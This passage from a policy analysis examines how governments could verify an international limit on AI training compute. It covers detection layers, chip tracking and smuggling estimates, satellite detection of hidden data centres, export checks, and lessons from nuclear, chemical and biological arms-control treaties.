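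| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps, which both sides can examine | Server-level taps are easier to build; analysing the data is unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | The makers of the sensors and the operators of the trusted cluster | Power meters exist; precise interpretation is unsolved |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know about breaches and false reports | Employees who are willing to speak | Could start quickly; reliability unclear |
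| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts and the host's reports | Interviewers who can spot a coordinated lie | Could start quickly; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | The verifier's own agencies | Already established; reliability unclear |

Security features in chips would show most clearly what a data centre is doing, because they record the work on the chip itself. But they have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so governments can't wait for every existing chip to become trustworthy.

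Engineers can add taps and sensors to existing data centres, although the best positions are hard to reach. A tap on the links between chips may have to handle about a terabyte a second, and fitting one would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the system. Links between servers carry about a tenth as much data, but tapping them reveals less. For precise results, a country might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices in total.

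Large AI projects are difficult to hide from the people who work on them. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host regularly send employees to an office that the verifier controls, so that a potential whistleblower could speak privately without attracting attention. The verifier could also show employees the parts of a report they know about and ask whether those parts are accurate.

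Interviews can expose a breach even when the person interviewed doesn't intend to reveal it. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the host's cooperation. A smaller country without strong agencies might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, though it would have to trust their findings.

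A host can weaken all three of these layers by confining a project to a few loyal employees, and AI that automates research would make this easier. But people would still have to build data centres and maintain the equipment. Employees may also notice tampering with the chips or sensors, so these layers help protect the technical ones.

### How much the layers add up to

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach, and the layers are independent. Each then misses it 70 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one catches it is:

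1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent

The 30 per cent figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured real detection rates for these layers. In the earlier deterrence example, an 88 per cent chance of detection would be enough if undetected cheating was worth 50, but not if it was worth 100. The second case requires 91 per cent, so each layer would have to catch about a third of breaches.

Shared weaknesses lower the combined detection rate. The technical layers may all depend on the same trusted cluster, and employees who deceive an interviewer are also unlikely to become whistleblowers. If the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and the three human layers did too, the six would detect no more than two independent layers. Their combined detection rate would be 1 − 0.7^2, or 51 per cent.

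Even a partial link between the layers' failures lowers the combined detection rate. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the host has found a way to defeat all six layers at once. Otherwise, each layer works independently and catches 37.5 per cent of breaches, so its overall rate is still 30 per cent. The combined rate is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^6), or about 75 per cent. Measuring each layer separately would not reveal this reduction. The governments should therefore use different suppliers, software and staff for different layers, even if this costs more.

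Adding layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of six independent layers had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 11 per cent. A verifier could require two layers to agree before accusing the host, but it would then miss more real breaches.

Strong evidence on one question can't make up for weak evidence on another. If the verifier would catch 88 per cent of breaches at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, a sensible cheat would use a hidden site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as roughly as reliable as its weakest part. Spending more on sensors at a well-monitored data centre may do less good than spending more on finding undeclared ones.

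### What is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, based on published research rather than new tests. Cloud billing records are ready to use now, since companies already collect data on chip-hours, power and network use. Power monitoring is also ready for detecting large sites, but no published study measures how often it mistakes other work for AI training.

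Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody was trying to deceive the software in those tests, and researchers haven't systematically tested it against a deceptive host. Even without deception, its 5 per cent error rate is about three times the 1.6 per cent margin in the compute account, although the two figures measure different things.

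Specialists disagree about how much to rely on classification. Baker and colleagues consider it a supplement, and Cankaya wants evidence that can identify each job. A commenter on the online version of Cankaya's paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, would use classification as an early warning, since a first defence only has to raise suspicion. Classification is useful for deciding which jobs to re-run, as long as the verifier also picks some at random.

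Meters built into chips to count operations are further from being ready. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the meters and another four years before enough chips have them, so an agreement that depended on them might have to wait five and a half to eight years. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Meanwhile, chip production may spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the same features everywhere.

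The taxonomy sets a more achievable standard for hardware security, which is to make tampering evident rather than impossible. International nuclear inspectors already use this standard. It also suits an AI agreement, because a host that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid leaving signs of tampering.

Cankaya's system and the traffic-fingerprinting device are designs without laboratory results. Cankaya wants to install his system in weeks or months, using mostly existing components, for less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's cost, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 20,000 chips at $30,000 each, those targets would be $60 million and $6 million. *If you can't trust then verify*, which explains the design in plain language and which Cankaya reviewed, stresses that many pieces still need extensive work.

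Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device is meant to work at sites with 100,000 or more chips. Because it monitors only traffic entering and leaving a site, it wouldn't directly stop a secret job inside, but it would make the results harder to take out unnoticed. The host would have to store all the underlying traffic for as long as the agreement required. The device's low cost would make it a sensible early test for American and Chinese engineers.

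### Can physical access replace missing technology?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They are right about tracking chips, because inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, install cameras and return to check that none had left. The high-tech alternative, chips that prove their location by exchanging signals with distant servers, would need better security than present chips have. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work presents in-person inspection as the low-tech way to track chips.

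Access can also partly replace tamper-proof hardware. Cankaya doubts that engineers will soon build equipment that a determined state can't tamper with, so he relies on guards, cameras and surprise inspections of components. Inspectors can check cables and bandwidth limits in the same way.

An inspector can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether they are training a model or answering questions. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the code or question the engineers, which could expose the secrets that the rest of the system protects. Human inspectors also couldn't keep up with the millions of jobs a day that Cankaya expects the system to screen. Scher and Thiergart themselves call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and say that most of the approaches they examined need years of research.

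With enough access, governments could check the amount of compute in a data centre today. Checking how a rival divides it between training and inference is much harder, except at sites where the wiring prevents large-scale training. This difference helps explain why experts disagree about how soon these checks will be ready. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts both the amount of compute and its division among the things that states can verify now or in the near future. Harack and colleagues put checks on what data centres run a few years away.

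If governments get taps installed now and the host stores its records, the verifier could re-examine old jobs when better software becomes available. A host tempted to cheat would then risk being caught by future methods as well as current ones. However, this would protect the other side only if the new software arrived before the host had gained a decisive lead by cheating.

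## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A government could pass every check at its declared data centres and still train a forbidden model on chips it never reported. To prevent this, other governments must track new chips from the factory to a monitored site and find the chips that buyers already had when the agreement began. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Finding existing chips can mean searching a large country for a building that looks like many others.

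### Three problems and eight proposals

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat finding undeclared chips, finding undeclared data centres and monitoring declared sites as three separate problems. They took the measures from eight published proposals, including the MIRI draft treaty and the studies by Baker, Harack and their colleagues, and sorted them by the problem each addresses. They then assessed which measures would still work if a lower compute threshold meant that smaller sites could break the rule.

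| Problem | Solved when | Measures most proposals share | Effect of a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of monitored chips | No monitored site breaks the rule | On-site inspectors (7 of 8), challenge inspections (6 of 8) | Costs rise, but the checks still work |
| Uncontrolled supply | All new chips enter monitored sites | Register of chip locations (7 of 8), production tracking (6 of 8) | Tracking still works, though secret factories eventually become feasible |
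| Hidden capacity | Monitors know every site above the threshold | Satellites (6 of 8), whistleblower protection (5 of 8) | Detection fails before the other measures |

The eight proposals contain 34 kinds of measure, of which 15 concern declared sites and only eight concern hidden capacity. Two of the proposals, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, contain no measures for finding hidden chips. Only four of the proposals set a limit on training compute, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

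Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first because small sites leave fewer traces and are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Detection also lacks the last resort that the other two problems have, since authorities can't switch off a data centre they haven't found. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, the authorities can cut its power, and if they lose track of new chips, they can halt production at a handful of factories.

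This technical argument leaves out the political question of how the United States and China would confirm each other's enforcement. A government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to cut the power to its own laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't recommend concentrating research on detection, since progress may be easier on the other two problems. Better tracking would still help by stopping hidden capacity from growing.

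### Following new chips

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on so few companies that it can be monitored. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data very quickly. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory.

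Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the monitored system, and would stop production at any factory where tracking was impossible.

Inspectors could compare the counts at each stage. Suppose a factory ships 100,000 processors, the packaging company rejects 4,000 as faulty, and monitored data centres report installing 95,000. The missing 1,000 might be a clerical error, but 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit, in 29 days. Inspectors could also count memory as a second check, because each type of processor needs a known amount of it.

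China's own chip production makes tracking harder. Huawei now supplies more of the country's AI computing power than Nvidia does, measured by rated speed, partly because official Nvidia exports to China paused, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese production still has serious weaknesses. American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing chips in large numbers, and the software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

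Chinese chips could already support a violation. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, so Horinger has that of roughly 78,000. It could probably perform 10^26 operations in less than two months.

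An agreement that tracked only TSMC's output would therefore miss a growing part of China's supply. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too, yet only three of the eight proposals include factory inspections. Halting production where tracking is impossible would mean asking Beijing to close an industry it is developing partly because of American export controls. Asking for regular production figures, and visits to check them, would be more realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories can't yet make frontier chips, because the plants are too large and complex, so the immediate risk is that known factories understate their output.

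### Counting the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for existing chips from Epoch AI, which estimated a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and about 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. These counts appear to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total.

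Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership data don't record which country a chip is in, and that a company may build data centres abroad. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used, public sources had located facilities housing only about 15 per cent of the world's chips. Epoch has since made rapid progress, and its *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at an estimated 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent.

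Most of the sites Epoch has located are in the United States, where companies publicise their projects and many local governments put building permits online. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque. China can therefore learn more about American data centres from public sources than the United States can about Chinese ones.

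Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the chips without a named owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The bound is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents would nearly match Colossus 2. A single site that large would need about a gigawatt of power and would be very hard to hide, so the greater concern is many smaller sites.

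Errors in global chip counts could also conceal a large stock. In April, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of its total, after finding it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice (*Changelog*, 2026). The error was almost as large as China's entire recorded stock, so inspectors can't find hidden chips simply by subtracting known chips from a global estimate.

Smuggled chips are the clearest evidence that an undeclared stock exists. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure in two ways:

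- It added up the shipments described in indictments and news reports, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and missed cases. It assumed that investigators had probably noticed about a quarter of the smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- It estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the volumes they handled. This gave about 700,000.

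The median would be roughly a third of China's total compute, enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would raise China's share of the 20.2 million from 5.5 to almost 9 per cent. A separate count, based mainly on customs records, gives a similar share. It found that about 10 per cent of AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). The counts cover different periods, so the match is only suggestive.

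ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two other estimates. Counting chips, including smuggled ones and rented Western computing, gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and estimating how much computing China's AI industry needs gives about 2.8 million. The writer admits that the second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. A treaty body could make the same comparison with better data. A country that used much more computing than its declared chips could supply would then have to explain the difference.

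If governments tracked all new chips, the existing chips they don't know about would become a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI finds that the new computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If the world's total grew at the same rate, the smuggled chips would fall from about 3 per cent of it to less than 1 per cent in 18 months. But they could still train a forbidden model, and better algorithms would make each one more useful.

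### A site at the edge of satellite detection

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW). Ten megawatts is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

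Cooling explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

Suppose a government runs an undeclared site with 10,000 H100s for 180 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so the site performs:

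10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The next table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three possible limits.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 79 years | 790 years |
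| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |

The 10 MW site would exceed a strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP in three days. A site a tenth the size would take a month, and satellites probably couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary commercial building. Satellites alone therefore can't verify compliance with the MIRI draft's limit.

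A looser threshold of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to enforce. To exceed it secretly, a cheat would need either a site that satellites can usually find or several years of training. Inspectors would also have longer to find the site than the training times in the table suggest, because satellite images can show land clearing and construction before any chips arrive.

The margin is smaller than it appears in the table. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. At the same utilisation, the 10 MW site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days instead of 289. The number of operations chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. After three years, the same 10 MW could support about four times as much computing, and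 a site that satellites could barely detect could reach 10^26 FLOP within weeks.

These results also hold only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. A site at the top of that range could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. 10^26 FLOP would therefore be a reasonable starting threshold only if governments combined satellite images with other evidence.

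### What each source of evidence adds

Satellites are the best way to start the search because a government can use them without the other side's permission. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation together, and compares images over time to follow construction. But images often don't show who owns the chips, and some large data centres lack the usual external signs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its general method but not the details of how to analyse an image. A treaty body would need a procedure that American and Chinese analysts could each repeat.

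Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above, because its power use is high and varies little between day and night. A search would also turn up many other data centres, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which use power steadily too. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and that probably leaves out many Chinese sites. Inspectors would need electricity companies to cooperate, so these records would be more useful under a treaty than for spying on a rival.

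Combining independent sources makes the search manageable. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings with heavy power use, and five of them are hidden AI sites. If satellite analysis flags 90 per cent of the AI sites and 2 per cent of the other buildings, the resulting list has four or five AI sites and about 100 false alarms. If a check of power records then keeps 80 per cent of the AI sites on the list and 10 per cent of the false alarms, inspectors have about 14 buildings to investigate, three or four of which are AI sites. The second check greatly reduces the number of inspections, but it lowers the chance of finding any given AI site from 90 to 72 per cent.

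Sales and customs records can reveal that chips are missing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could also point to an undeclared site. They also suggest checking the design of declared buildings for hidden rooms, as international nuclear inspectors do.

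Whistleblowers can identify a building that would not stand out in images, though a small site has fewer workers who could report it. Criminal investigations can also uncover past shipments, since one arrest may expose years of earlier deals.

Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources with intercepted communications and informants. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country. Outsiders don't know how small a site the agencies can find. A government may be unwilling to reveal how it found a site, which would make it harder to convince other parties.

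### Checks for exported chips

The United States already has a reason to track chips abroad, which is to find out whether buyers are diverting them to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that could begin within about a year and rates the effectiveness, maturity and intrusiveness of each. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on test results.

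| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace export documents | Low | Low | Relatively established |
| Inspect data centres in person | High | High | Established |
| Inspect with fixed video cameras | Medium | Medium, for set-up only | Relatively established |
| Direct staff through a live video tour | Medium | Medium | Relatively established |
| Recall randomly chosen chips | High | Medium | New |
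| Locate chips by signal delay | High | Low | New |
| Investigate buyers more thoroughly | Medium | Low | Established |
| Audit sellers' checks on buyers | Medium | Low | Relatively established |
| Compare declared use with the buyer's business | Low | Low | Relatively established |
| Audit how much compute cloud companies supply | Medium | Medium | New |

Avellar and Grunewald considered cost when they chose the ten checks but didn't rate it. They describe in-person inspections as costly and labour-intensive, and therefore best for high-risk exports. Video costs less but is easier to fake. Locating chips by signal delay would require built-in software for the chips, costing less than $1 million, and a network of servers, costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors to do much of the work because the Bureau of Industry and Security has few staff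 for the number of chips it controls.

They suggest that the same checks could help monitor a future AI agreement, but not all of them would transfer well. Checks on buyers and paperwork are designed to catch companies or smugglers deceiving the authorities. Under a treaty, the host government might itself be cheating and could supply false business records. These checks would still help in third countries such as Malaysia, where the local government might want to stop smuggling. Audits of cloud companies could also help enforce a training cap at declared sites. They have a more immediate use too, because Washington's November rule on remote access depends on how much computing Chinese companies rent.

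The three highly rated checks are the best candidates for a treaty. One of them, signal delay, can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, which should make it more acceptable to a rival. However, it works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, and China is unlikely to trust servers that Nvidia runs. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that an adversary could manipulate the measurements, so their high rating seems generous if a determined state is trying to evade the check.

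Recalling random chips would avoid sending inspectors into a data centre. Under the American version, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby embassy or trade office. A treaty could use a neutral site in each country instead. If 5 per cent of registered chips were missing, 60 random requests would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. If only 1 per cent were missing, the same chance would take about 300 requests. A stricter limit on missing chips would therefore require more recalls.

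In-person inspections work with any manufacturer's chips, including Huawei's, but they are the most intrusive check, and inspectors can still be fooled. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors while smuggling chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors confirm who is showing them around and test whether the equipment works.

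All three checks are most useful with a register of which chips should be where, and none would find a hidden site full of unrecorded chips. Washington could start the register with licensed exports, whose buyers it already knows. Its January 2026 rule could allow up to one million chips to go to China, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). To cover Chinese-made chips, Washington would need production figures from Beijing, which would probably ask in return for a similar account of the much larger number of chips in the United States.

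## Inspectors, secrets and the record of arms control

Inspectors will have to enter a rival's data centres to count the chips. The United States and China could inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles. They could also give the work to an international body, or combine the two approaches. The choice affects how soon inspections can start, who gets close to the host's secrets and who will believe the results.

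### Who has inspected whom

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 arms control specialists and students for two days to study its records of past agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 mechanisms but counts 31 agreements.

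| Who inspects | Two-country treaties (61 mechanisms) | Larger treaties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty, or an existing one | 5% | 47% |

International bodies account for 21 per cent of the mechanisms, but they carry out nine of the 13 used when one state suspects another. They also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues add that international inspectors usually get access to wider areas, while rival states look more closely at individual items.

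These figures show which mechanisms governments chose, not whether they worked. Each treaty contributes about three mechanisms on average, so the 99 mechanisms aren't independent cases. The pattern still makes practical sense, because two countries need only one pair of inspection teams, while ten countries inspecting each other would form 45 pairs.

| | Parties inspect each other | International body | Combination |
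|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can start soon after two governments agree | Slow, because many states must agree on staff, money and rules | The parties start while the body is being set up |
| Secrecy | A rival's own experts enter the site | Fewer rivals enter, but staff from many countries handle the findings | The parties count equipment, and a joint office holds the sensitive records |
| Credibility | High for the inspecting government, low for everyone else | High for other countries, though a great power may still want its own evidence | Both rivals see the evidence, and others get a neutral report |

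Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since 1991, under a joint agency that works alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### Accounting for declared material

The IAEA works like an auditor. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors measure the material, compare buildings with their plans, and use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports, or about 11 days for each site.

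An AI inspectorate could be of similar size or smaller. Inspecting each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts for 11 days a year would take roughly 3,700 to 14,600 days in total.

The IAEA's record suggests that accounting works at declared nuclear sites but can miss secret ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a weapon from a declared site under the agency's standard agreements. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while under those agreements. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and other governments learned how far the programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War.

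The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites and partly because wider access was politically unacceptable. Governments later wrote an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit many more places with 24 hours' notice and, with some conditions, take samples anywhere in a country. Each state had to accept it separately, so the gap closed slowly. An AI agreement should therefore include a right to visit undeclared sites from the start, even if the parties rarely use it at first.

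However, a legal right to inspect does not guarantee access. Five months after the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) said its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but that full inspections had not resumed.

### Rivals counting each other's missiles

In 1972 the Soviet Union rejected inspectors as potential spies, so the first treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms relied on satellites. By 1988 both countries had accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, watching every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could use equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads to tell similar missiles apart, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

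The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, and its successor, New START, applied similar methods to long-range missiles. Each side told the other where its weapons were, and inspectors checked a sample. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the first treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, so counting launchers gave an upper limit on deployed warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles, and the host put soft covers over the warheads to hide their design.

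AI inspectors could adapt the older rule by assigning each type of chip a fixed top speed. At 10^15 operations a second each, 3,100 H100s running for a year could not complete 10^26 operations. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could therefore clear a site with that many H100s or fewer by counting them, provided the site wasn't training a model jointly with others. Larger sites would still need the more detailed checks on how operators use their chips.

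New START also allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* This quota helped diplomatically because a government could carry out an inspection without accusing anyone.

New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, a question inspectors might have settled. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification.

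### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI because its inspectors visit private companies with trade secrets to protect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, has about 100 inspectors. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. But AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions in Syria in May 2026, more than a decade after the country joined the convention.

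Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, the OPCW (2025) reported that no member had ever requested one. The United States accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never requested a challenge inspection. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

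A government has several reasons to avoid requesting a challenge inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused state may retaliate. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and makes the suspect look innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a great-power patron. China and the United States are themselves great powers, so the problem would be at least as serious for AI.

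Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would suit declared sites with working sensors, though frequent false alarms could exhaust everyone's patience. Hidden sites would have no sensors, so a quota like New START's would work better for them. Each government could visit a fixed number of undeclared buildings a year without giving a reason. If satellite images and power records left 14 suspicious buildings, a quota of five a year would take almost three years to cover them, so the quota would have to match the number of suspicious buildings.

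### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped create it, then secretly built a germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Defectors later described the programme to Western governments, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

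This deception was easy because the same laboratories and skills serve peaceful and military purposes in biology, as they do in AI. Under a similar ban on dangerous AI, a government could hide a forbidden project inside an ordinary company. Without inspections, other governments had little chance to confirm their suspicions about the Soviet programme, though the case doesn't prove that inspections would have stopped it.

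Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The American drug industry lobbied against them because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members did not set up a new group to discuss verification until 2022. By August 2026 the group had provisionally settled most of its report, including much of the wording on what future discussions of verification should cover, but it had only five working days left, in December, to finish. The Italian ambassador warned that the process might implode without an agreement, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports. AI companies have at least as much to lose from inspections as drug companies, so negotiators should involve them before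 drafting the rules.

### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, used the Alva Myrdal Centre's data to score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is. The score combines six features of an agreement: how many mechanisms it has, how much inspectors can see, whether the inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, its provisions on satellites and other national surveillance, and how many stages of a weapon's life it covers. The first two carry the most weight.

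| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, so more dangerous weapons tend to get stronger checks. There are large exceptions, such as biological weapons, which Wan and colleagues attribute mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted equally strict checks and were equally able to carry them out, whereas agreements among many countries had weaker checks even for equally dangerous weapons.

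The scores are better for comparing treaties at the top and bottom of the table than for ranking treaties with similar scores. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect any station at any time, yet it scores slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no inspections. Researchers with different priorities would also choose different weights.

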